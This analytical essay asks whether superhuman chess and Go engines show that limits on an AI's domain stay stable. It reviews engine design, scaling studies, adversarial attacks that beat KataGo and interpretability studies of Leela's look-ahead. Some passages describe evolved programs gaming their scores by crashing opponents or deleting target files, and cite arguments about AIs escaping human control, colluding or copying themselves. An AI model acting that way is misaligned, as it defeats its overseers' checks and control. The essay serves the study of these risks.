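# Superhuman Narrow Searchers as Evidence That Domain Restriction Is Stable

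## What does it mean to say that a domain restriction is stable?

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that does one kind of task, such as playing chess, predicting the shape of a protein or proving theorems. At some of these tasks, it now outperforms every human expert. In chess, the most familiar case, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and computers had definitively passed the best humans by 2005, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Chess engines kept improving. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts the strongest engine's Elo rating at 3643 in 2024. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten times as much in games between them.

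Throughout this period, chess engines have only chosen chess moves. Nobody has reported an engine that looked for extra games to win or formed a picture of the person it was playing. Some writers on AI safety treat this as evidence that AI systems in general can become extremely capable at one thing while a domain restriction holds. A domain restriction is a limit that developers set, through a system's design, training data or instructions, on what the system models, what it outputs and what counts towards its score. Whether the history of chess supports these writers' view depends a good deal on what "stable" means, which can be at least three different things.

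### What a chess engine searches and what it models

Search means generating candidate moves, plans or solutions, scoring them and choosing by score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper on AI systems that learn to pursue objectives, defines an "optimizer" similarly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer in this sense because its designer did the searching. Training algorithms do search, since they look through possible settings of a network's parameters. So a system may search while it runs, or it may be the product of a search that ended before anyone used it, and the term "narrow searcher" covers both.

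AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, illustrates the other terms. Its action space, the set of outputs it can produce, is a fixed list. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the chess version as an 8 × 8 × 73 grid, which gives 4,672 moves. Each of the 64 squares a piece can start from has 73 possible moves: 56 queen moves, 8 knight moves, and 9 pawn promotions to a piece other than a queen. Most of these moves are illegal in any given position, and the program sets their probability to zero before it chooses. Its input is the arrangement of pieces over the last eight positions, plus the colour to play, a move count and some markers for special rules such as castling. A finished game scores −1, 0 or +1.

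Within these limits, AlphaZero does have a domain model, a representation of its own task. Silver and colleagues gave it the rules of each game, which it uses to work out what position a series of moves would lead to and whether the game is over. Training can also produce a domain model. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, was not given the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict only what it needed for planning (the reward, the likely outcome and the promising moves) and let its internal states take whatever form helped it make those predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi.

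A wider world model would represent things outside the task, including people, computers and the system itself. MuZero is a slightly better test than AlphaZero of whether such a model develops without being built in, because its designers didn't specify what its model should contain. But MuZero observed only the game, so it had little information from which to learn a wider model.

### The argument in premises

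Written out in steps, the argument from narrow systems runs as follows.

1. Chess and Go engines, protein-structure predictors and theorem provers exceed or rival the best humans at one kind of problem.
2. They reached that level through large gains in capability, from more computing power, more training or better methods.
3. Nobody has found that any of them acquired a model of the wider world or goals beyond its task.
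4. If capability by itself widened what a system models, wants or can do, gains of that size would have produced visible widening in at least one of them.
5. So capability does not by itself widen a system.
6. The systems that do have wide models and many kinds of output had broad training, meaning training on data from many domains, and developers who wanted wide systems for commercial reasons.
7. So broad training and commercial pressure cause the widening, and a domain restriction is stable where both are absent.

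Some researchers defend parts of this view. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that systems for chess, protein structure or cancer detection probably lack the general knowledge needed to escape human control, even when they outperform both humans and the most powerful general systems at their own task. The impact statement of *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a DeepMind paper on chess, sets aside concerns about large-scale training for closed domains, arguing that such domains have limited real-world impact. Both papers present these views as reasonable judgements by people who know the systems well, but neither tests them.

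The argument depends mostly on premise 4. A program that can only output chess moves could not display a wider goal if it had one, and a program whose only input is the board has almost no material for a wider model. If widening was impossible for these systems at any strength, its absence is weak evidence about systems in which it is possible. Premise 3 also has a weakness, since it relies on nobody having found something, and the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly people looked.

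In the argument above, "narrow" describes the range of things a system models and does. Kriuk (2026), in the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, instead calls a system narrow when humans have to adapt it to each new setting. By that standard, most large language models are narrow. Kriuk also treats capability and narrowness as separate axes, but because the meaning of "narrow" differs, this agrees with step 5 only in wording.

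### Persistence, containment and restraint

A domain restriction may be stable in three senses, any of which can fail while another holds. Persistence means that the restriction survives more training and more computing power. Containment means that the search stays within what the designers intended. Restraint means that developers choose to keep the restriction from one generation of systems to the next, so it describes the people and companies who build the systems rather than the systems themselves.

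A domain restriction can persist without containing a system's effects. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection, describes a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas at Austin in which programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry was a neural network that took in the board and put out a move, encoded in a way that allowed enormous coordinates. As the network evolved, versions that opened with a very distant move began to win many games. The opposing programs tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. The network only ever put out moves, and nothing in the story suggests that it represented memory or computers. The distant moves were selected only because they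 won. But they won because of a fault in other people's software, which was not part of the game the students had set out to play.

The restriction on each MuZero network held, so a network trained on Go played Go. But the developers showed no restraint about the method itself, which they were widening on purpose. Schrittwieser and colleagues applied it to 57 Atari video games as well as board games, and they argued that earlier planning programs had been kept out of robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants because they needed known rules. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the same movement across the field, from systems for specific tasks towards general-purpose ones. The fact that any single Go network stayed within its domain is therefore little evidence about whether AI will stay narrow.

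There is no example from chess of restraint without persistence, and the clearest illustration is hypothetical. It comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In the hypothetical, developers train a system to predict strings of text and never give it any other task. Carlsmith thinks that with enough optimisation such a system could come to make plans internally, using a broad model of the real world, without its designers expecting this or even being able to tell. The developers would have kept the task the same, but the limit on what the system models would not have lasted.

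### Restriction by construction, by data and by instruction

AlphaZero's design restricts it to a list of 4,672 moves. More training changes which moves the program prefers, and a longer search changes how well it chooses, but neither adds a move to the list. In a discussion under the forum post *Chess bots do not have goals*, a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extreme danger from advanced AI, attributes the safety of chess programs to this restriction. If a system has few possible outputs, people can generate them all in advance and check whether any is dangerous, but they cannot do this for a general system.

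How much protection this gives depends on what an output does once it leaves the system. On the infinite tic-tac-toe board, no one could have listed all the possible moves, and inspecting them only as moves in the game would not have revealed that some of them crashed other programs. Restricting a system to one type of output can also mean very little when the type is "computer program". *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how researchers evolved repairs for faulty software and scored each candidate by how closely its output matched a target stored in text files. One candidate deleted the target files when it ran, and after that every candidate received a perfect score.

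Training data alone can also restrict a system to one domain. The chess system in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and only its training data tie it to chess. The method needs an already strong source of chess judgements to label its training positions, and the paper considers the network unlikely to outperform that source significantly. This likely limit is reassuring, but it makes the network weaker evidence for the argument, which needs systems whose capability grew greatly.

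Bengio and colleagues propose deliberately restricting a system's training data. A safe general model would generate synthetic data for one field, and developers would train a narrow system on it, choosing the field so that the system gains no expertise in areas such as persuasion or hacking. Bengio and colleagues expect strong assurance that the system could not escape human control by itself, even if it were superhuman in its field. But if the system is an agent that aims to preserve itself, they say it might still collude with other agents whose skills complement its own, or find a way to create more capable versions of itself.

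Chess engines cannot show whether construction or data does more to keep a domain restriction stable, because both are narrow in a chess engine. *Chess bots do not have goals* and the MIRI staff member disagree on this question. The author comes to think that the narrowness of the training environment matters more than the number of outputs. For example, a language model trained to play chess could output any text, but the author expects it to become good at chess without acquiring a desire to win or a preference for chess, since the training would reward neither. Nobody in the discussion offers an experiment to test this prediction.

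The remaining method is to take a general model, broadly trained to perform many kinds of task, and instruct it to do only one. The model keeps its knowledge of the world and its ability to produce other outputs. Bengio and colleagues warn that a small ambiguity in a safety instruction can lead to a large departure from its intended meaning as the system uses more computation to plan. If they are right, greater capability makes a restriction by instruction less reliable, but it doesn't change AlphaZero's list of moves. In that case, decades of chess engines staying within their domain are poor evidence that a capable general model will stay within a task because someone told it to.

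### Planning without strategic awareness

The phrase "goals beyond its task" in premise 3 raises the question of whether a chess engine has goals at all. Carlsmith offers two helpful terms. The first is agentic planning, which means that a system uses a model of the world to work out which actions would serve its objectives, and then carries them out. AlphaGo (DeepMind's earlier Go program), AlphaZero and MuZero qualify, while thermostats and bottle caps don't. Carlsmith is undecided about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, because it is unclear how far it represents the long-term consequences of its actions.

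To be strategically aware, a planner must also have models broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. As a rough test, the system should be able to predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it should use the same models when it plans. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, but AlphaGo clearly falls short because, in Carlsmith's words, "its models are limited to the Go board".

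Bengio and colleagues likewise call a chess program goal-directed, because it prefers winning to losing. *Chess bots do not have goals* objects that such a program never baits a weak opponent into a mistake, never seeks out another game and does not react when the opponent makes an illegal move. It argues that many different objectives look like "trying to win" if one considers only valid chess moves, and that training cannot select among them for situations beyond the board. Both sides agree that the program's choices favour winning within chess and that it does nothing outside chess, which is all that premise 3 requires. But the objection makes it harder to generalise from chess, because if training leaves the program's objective undefined beyond the board, the record does not show that its goals would stay modest if it could see and do more.

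Carlsmith does not expect AI as a whole to stay as narrow as AlphaGo, for three reasons. The first is usefulness. Many tasks people want to automate, from running a company to designing experiments, seem to need or benefit from planning with a broad picture of the world. The second is available techniques. The most efficient way to build a system for a valuable task may be to train a broad planner and then adapt it, even if a narrower design would do. The third is byproducts of sophistication, because planning and strategic awareness might arise in a sufficiently optimised system without anyone aiming for them. Only this third reason contradicts the claim that capability does not by itself widen a system. The first two closely resemble the commercial pressure and broad training that the argument already treats as causes of widening. Carlsmith places the most weight on usefulness, and would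 be substantially reassured to find that strategically aware planners have no special advantage at the tasks people want done.

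## What happens to chess and Go engines as they get stronger?

Carlsmith's third reason for expecting AI to widen was that planning with a broad picture of the world might arise as a byproduct of sophistication. Chess and Go engines are a natural place to look for this, because they have grown stronger for decades and people have kept detailed records of their progress. Knowing how an engine chooses a move helps us judge what those gains changed. Stockfish and AlphaZero represent the two main designs.

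### How Stockfish chooses a move

Stockfish is an open-source chess engine, developed by volunteers, that chooses its moves by minimax search. Given a position, it generates its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on, building a tree of possible games. An evaluation function scores the position at the end of each branch, with higher scores better for Stockfish. The program then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side always picks its best move.

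The tree grows far too quickly to search in full, so Stockfish skips the parts that can't affect its choice. Suppose it has calculated that move A is worth at least +0.3, then finds a reply to move B that leaves it at −0.5. The opponent could always choose that reply, so B is worth −0.5 at most, and Stockfish can drop B without looking at the other replies. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the result of the search. Stockfish also takes shortcuts that can go wrong, such as searching unpromising moves less deeply. The 2016 version's evaluation was accurate only for quiet positions, so the program first played out any unresolved captures and checks, according to Silver and colleagues' AlphaZero paper.

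At that time the evaluation was a weighted sum of hand-designed features, such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. In 2020, the Stockfish developers added a small neural network in version 12, using a design that came from shogi programs and runs on an ordinary processor. Doggers reports a gain of 130 Elo points in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The developers removed the handcrafted evaluation altogether in Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024.

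Stockfish therefore now learns its evaluation. The developers feed the network only facts about the board, although a learned evaluation is where one might look for a wider model. Stockfish 18 added inputs for threatened pieces, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. The scores for the training positions come from another chess program, Leela Chess Zero.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

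AlphaZero uses a larger neural network and a more selective search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess about where to search, and a value, which estimates the result of the game. The program then uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs a series of simulations, 800 per move during training. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position not yet in the search tree. The network evaluates the new position, and the program includes that value in the running average for every move along the line.

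At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest score. Silver and colleagues explain the scoring rule only in words, but Schrittwieser and colleagues print it for MuZero, which used the same constants as AlphaZero in board games:

score = Q + K × P × √T ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and T is the number that have tried any move from this position. K is 1.25 + ln((T + 19,653) ÷ 19,652), which stays close to 1.25 unless T is very large. Q favours moves that have done well so far, and the rest of the formula adds a bonus for moves with a high P and a low N.

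Take an invented position with three moves, after 100 simulations. The square root of T is 10 and K is 1.255.

| Move | Tries (N) | Average value (Q) | Probability (P) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.103 | 0.653 |
| B | 35 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.139 | 0.639 |
| C | 5 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.209 | 0.659 |

Move C has the lowest average and the lowest probability, but the search has tried it so rarely that its score is the highest, so the next simulation goes through C. Suppose it ends in a position that the network values at 0.15. C's average falls to 0.40 and its bonus shrinks to 0.180, so its score drops to 0.580. The simulation after that goes through A. If the search stopped here, AlphaZero would play A in a match, because A has the most tries.

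Training turns the results of these searches into lessons for the network. AlphaZero starts with random parameters and plays both sides of each game. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce this quantity:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the actual result, z, with the network's predicted value, v. The second compares each move's share of the simulations, π, with the network's probabilities, p. The last term discourages large parameters. In the example, A received 60 of 101 simulations, a share of 0.59, so training would raise the network's probability for A from 0.50 towards 0.59. A better network improves the next search, which then gives the network better targets.

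The chess version of AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. In a 2017 match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. These results don't show whether AlphaZero-style networks also look ahead internally before any tree search begins.

### Where the restriction sits

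In both designs, the limits come from how people connected the program to the game. AlphaZero's chess network receives 119 grids of numbers describing the board and the state of the game, and its Go network receives 17. The Go network can output only 362 moves, which are the 361 points on the board and a pass. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the chess, shogi and Go versions used the same method but did not share any knowledge.

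The opponent appears in these inputs only as pieces or stones on the board. When AlphaZero searches, it uses the same network to pick moves for both sides, so its only model of an opponent is a copy of itself. It has no representation of a weak player, which is probably enough to explain why such a program never baits one into a mistake.

Stockfish has a similar boundary in ordinary code. Version 19 checks the positions and commands it receives, and prints an error message and shuts down if one is invalid. A stronger evaluation network would not change that check.

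MuZero tests what happens when developers remove some of this built-in structure. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to determine the position after a move, the list of legal moves and the end of the game, and MuZero uses learned substitutes for all three. One part of its network turns the observed board into a set of internal numbers. Another takes those numbers and a possible move, and produces the next set of numbers and any reward. A third predicts the best moves and the likely result. MuZero still receives the list of legal moves for the actual board, but not for later positions in its search, where it soon learns to avoid moves that never occur in its training games.

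MuZero's learned model was good enough to plan with. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Go with searches of about a tenth of a second. When they later let it search for up to ten seconds per move, it still played as well as AlphaZero did with a perfect simulator.

MuZero's learned model was still a model of the game. Its internal state doesn't even have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board, and nothing in self-play would reward the network for representing the computer or the people running it.

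### What more computing power buys

Several researchers have measured how AlphaZero's method improves with scale, using games small enough that they could train many versions. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and try to connect opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against one another in about 700 million games to rate them. The ratings were set so that a program that plays perfectly on these boards scores zero.

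Between random play and perfect play, ratings rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Jones says that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time, a gap of about 120 points. This figure is rounded, since the 500-point slope implies about 150 points per doubling, or a win rate of 70 per cent. Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

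Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a network had reached some key insight, but found only smooth curves. He points out that a very simple model gives the same two-thirds result. If each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins, a player with twice the compute wins two thirds of the time. Jones suggests that a stronger Hex player may likewise have a larger pool of strategies to pick from, though he says the match could be a coincidence. If he is right about the pool, extra compute gives a player more strategies of the same kind.

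Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran a similar experiment on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players rotate a quarter of the board each turn and try to line up five tokens. They varied the width of the network from 4 to 256 neurons per layer, repeated each training run six times and rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players. They defined strength so that a player twice as strong as its opponent is expected to score two thirds of the points. Strength rose in proportion to the number of parameters raised to a power of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, as long as training was not cut short. It also rose in proportion to compute raised to a power of 0.55 in both games, when the best network size was used for each amount of compute.

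With a power of 0.55, doubling the compute gives an expected score of about 59 per cent, less than in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why the results differ, but they suggest the type of game or the shape of the networks as possible reasons. Improvement levelled off near perfect play in both of their games. The largest Connect Four players came within 10 Elo points of a program that solves the game exactly, so adding more parameters could barely improve them.

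Larger networks do not always play better, even within a single game. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that AlphaZero agents playing checkers and Oware, an African board game, improved with network size up to a point and then got worse. Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play does not explain the limit. In these two games, many lines of play converge on a fairly small set of endings, so late positions are unusually common in the training data. The larger networks became more accurate on these endings and less accurate on early positions, which matter more for winning.

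In all of these experiments, the researchers enlarged the networks, trained them longer or both, and Jones also enlarged the board. Within each game, the kinds of input, the rules for moves and the definition of a win stayed the same. The networks got better, or occasionally worse, at handling positions in that game. This supports the claim that a domain restriction can persist through large gains in capability. But the researchers measured only how well the networks played and evaluated positions, and those measurements could not have revealed a model of anything beyond the game if one had formed.

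### Engine strength in 2026

Chess engines are still improving. The newest major release, Stockfish 19, dates from 5 September 2026, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds* (2026). Its developers report a gain of up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18, which means an expected score of about 56 per cent against it. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over Stockfish 17 and can search more than 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware.

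Computer Chess Index (2026) rated Stockfish 9, from February 2018, at 3083 in fast games and Stockfish 18, from January 2026, at 3553. In its slowest category, the rating rose from 3397 to 3665. This rise is probably smaller partly because strong engines with plenty of time draw most of their games, which compresses the Elo scale. In 2020, the Stockfish developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would be an even match for a human world champion who had a thousand times as long to think. Version 18 is rated almost 400 points above version 11 in fast games.

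Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design, was for years Stockfish's main rival in the Top Chess Engine Championship. It lost the finals of seasons 23 to 28, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points in each, according to Blass (2026), *TCEC S29 Superfinal*. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports that Leela missed the final in 2026. Stockfish then beat a newer engine, Reckless, over 100 games to win its twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela's updates are as narrow as Stockfish's. Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 v0.32.1* mainly improved timing and memory use and fixed bugs, including two in the handling of en passant, a special pawn capture.

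All this effort has gone into playing the same game better, for reasons that have more to do with the developers than with the engines. The game itself also limits what strength can achieve. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, a forum post comparing narrow and general AI, observes that AlphaZero found no secret shortcut to winning at chess and rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. The post uses typical ratings to estimate that a grandmaster should beat AlphaZero if AlphaZero starts without its queen. It reports no games that test this, and the estimate assumes that a missing piece lowers a player's rating by the same number of points at every level of play.

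Several replies to the post argue that chess is too constrained to generalise from. In Go, where players have many more options, programs overturned human opinion about openings, and professionals copied them. In tic-tac-toe, at the other extreme, a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child. If the replies are right, a very capable system could change a richer domain more than engines have changed chess. That is a reason not to treat the modest effects of superhuman chess as a general rule about superhuman AI, though it doesn't show that capability would widen the domain.

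### Blocked positions and adversarial opponents

Even the best engines misjudge some positions that a beginner can understand. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, another forum post, describes a position in which White has extra pieces but cannot break through, so Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. Chess players call this kind of defence a fortress. Stockfish scored the position as winning for White until its search came close enough to the draw that the rules impose after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. According to the post, Leela does no better.

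Stockfish makes this mistake because, when its search finds no line that reaches a draw, it has to rely on its evaluation of positions in which White still has more pieces. A person can see, without following any line to its end, that nothing will ever change. According to a reply to the post, the problem lasted because Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a long series of games between versions of the engine. Fortresses are so rare that recognising them hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra code. The reply suggests that a slightly weaker Stockfish could probably avoid the mistake. The Stockfish 18 developers have since said that their engine evaluates fortresses "significantly better", though they gave no figures in their announcement.

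Go programs turned out to have a more serious weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the leading Go engine. These adversaries won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by steering KataGo into positions where it blundered, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

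Wang and colleagues found that KataGo remained vulnerable to the attack even after being trained against it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences: training on positions that people had constructed to resemble the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped known attacks, but none withstood new adversaries trained to beat the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the original, known as the cyclic attack because it involves stones that form a ring. So the programs had learned to handle particular examples, but the underlying error remained. These 2024 results don't rule out a better defence since then.

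### Are the engines strong optimizers?

Despite these failures, engines are still optimizers under the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, so the failures don't rule them out as a test of what strong optimization does. When Stockfish misjudges a fortress, it is still searching for the move with the highest score, but the score is wrong. An engine maximizes an estimate of how well it is doing, and that estimate is reliable mainly in the kinds of position that come up in its training and testing. Self-play produces an enormous number of these positions, but it can leave out ones that only a very strange opponent would aim for.

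Calling an engine "superhuman" therefore means that it beats people who play it in the ordinary way. It can still be no better than people in some positions, and someone may find a way to beat it. This qualifies the first premise of the argument from narrow systems, but I would still count the engines as evidence.

Chess and Go engines are far stronger than any person against ordinary opponents, and people learned to beat the Go programs only after a computer search had found the method. Those losses show that an engine can lack competence in parts of its own game.

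The Go adversaries, like the tic-tac-toe network that won by crashing its opponents, came from a search for anything that would beat a particular program. Both searches found a fault that nobody had meant to be part of the contest. But the Go adversaries had to place stones on an ordinary board, and they exploited a fault in KataGo's evaluation of the position, so the effects of their unexpected method stayed within the game of Go.

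## Do chess-playing networks plan internally, and about what?

AlphaZero's tree search stays within chess because programmers wrote it that way, and training changes only the network that guides it. But a network might also learn to search internally, as part of the calculation that turns a position into a preferred move. No one would have specified what that search covers, so it could in principle cover anything the network represents. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that pursues goals through this kind of internal search. Later researchers have studied whether such goals could differ from the ones training rewards.

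Researchers have studied game-playing networks to find out whether narrow systems contain learned searches. They examine the networks' activations, which are the numbers a network computes between its input and output. The most detailed work is on Leela Chess Zero and networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Look-ahead in Leela's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the part of Leela that gives each legal move a probability, with the tree search switched off. On its own, this network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer with 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads that move information between squares. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it has stored about the square where a piece will land later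 in the game.

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that a player could hardly solve without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line, and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the knight never goes there.

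The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that greatly altered Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original position while replacing the activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. If the right move became much less likely, that square held information the network needed. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

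Jenner and colleagues also used ablation, which means setting part of the network to zero and measuring how the output changes. One attention head, L12H12, often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Deleting that connection lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads carry information along the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight. In puzzles with longer lines, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads that matched the piece making that move. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles, which suggests that the network uses such heads to compute what the piece would do after landing there.

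Finally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations. It identified the landing square of the third move with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so the first probe was not computing the answer by itself.

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that Leela represents some later moves and uses them to choose the present one. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary games, because the researchers selected unusually difficult positions. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the final puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as Leela's first move, compared with 47 per cent before filtering. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed elsewhere.

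### Does Leela compare different lines?

Jenner and colleagues examined only the best line in each puzzle, but a search has to consider alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined both longer lines and competing ones in the same network.

Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected Leela's choice in most of the puzzle types Cruz tested. Patching that of the seventh move, the player's own fourth, had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network, so seven moves seems close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Cruz also found that L12H12 is more specialised than the averages suggested. It matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, especially when the line ends in checkmate. But it can carry information back from the fifth move as well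 as the third, so the network seems to reuse one method at different distances.

To study competing lines, Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent each and predicted the continuations of both lines with high confidence. Only about 600 of 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. The later moves of both lines therefore seem to influence which first move Leela chooses.

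That still doesn't show that the network compares the lines internally. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to one, so anything that makes one move less likely makes the others more likely. Two calculations that never interacted before the output could therefore produce the pattern Cruz found.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that BT4, a newer Leela network, calculates different moves largely separately. The researchers split the network's activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a square that a bishop can reach. For each position, they listed the 100 features with the most influence on each of the top two moves. On average, 7 per cent of the features on the combined list influenced both moves. In positions where BT4 strongly preferred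 one move, switching off a feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67 per cent, but changed those for the other move by less than 2 per cent.

Leela's network arguably searches in the broad sense, since it scores every legal move and some of the scores depend on later moves. But these experiments do not show it dropping a line of play after finding a strong reply, or using what it has found to decide where to look next, as a programmed tree search does. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or has learned sophisticated pattern matching.

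### When look-ahead finds the move but Leela plays another

Even when Leela's look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the network finally chose a different move. Using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, along with 23,601 that the network solved.

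The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network has learned a general preference for safe play, which helps in most games but overrides the correct answer here. To test this, they adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led it to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had previously solved.

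Leela's training objective does not explain the mistake. The developers train the network to match the results of a tree search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent 93 per cent of its simulations on the correct move. The network probably learned to favour safe moves from more ordinary positions. However, the researchers tested this explanation on only one network, and they measured safety with hand-written scores from an old version of Stockfish. "Safe play" may only roughly describe the moves that the late layers favour.

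Leela can therefore compute an answer that never appears in its moves, which is another reason not to rely on play alone to judge what an engine models.

### Plans in Sokoban

Leela was trained to reproduce the conclusions of a tree search, which favored learning to look ahead. Sokoban networks learned to plan without a search to imitate. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. Researchers trained these networks by reward alone, without programming in a search or a model of how the game works.

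In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes to read, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off that square. Drawn on the board, these directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network began with a route that would not work and then replaced it. The researchers take this as a sign of evaluation, but it is their least certain evidence because it rests on individual examples.

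The evidence that plans influence actions is stronger. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activations to favour the long one. The network then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases when the routes were for the player, and in 56 to 81 per cent when they were for a box, depending on the layer edited. Its plans also improved when the researchers made it stand still for five steps before acting.

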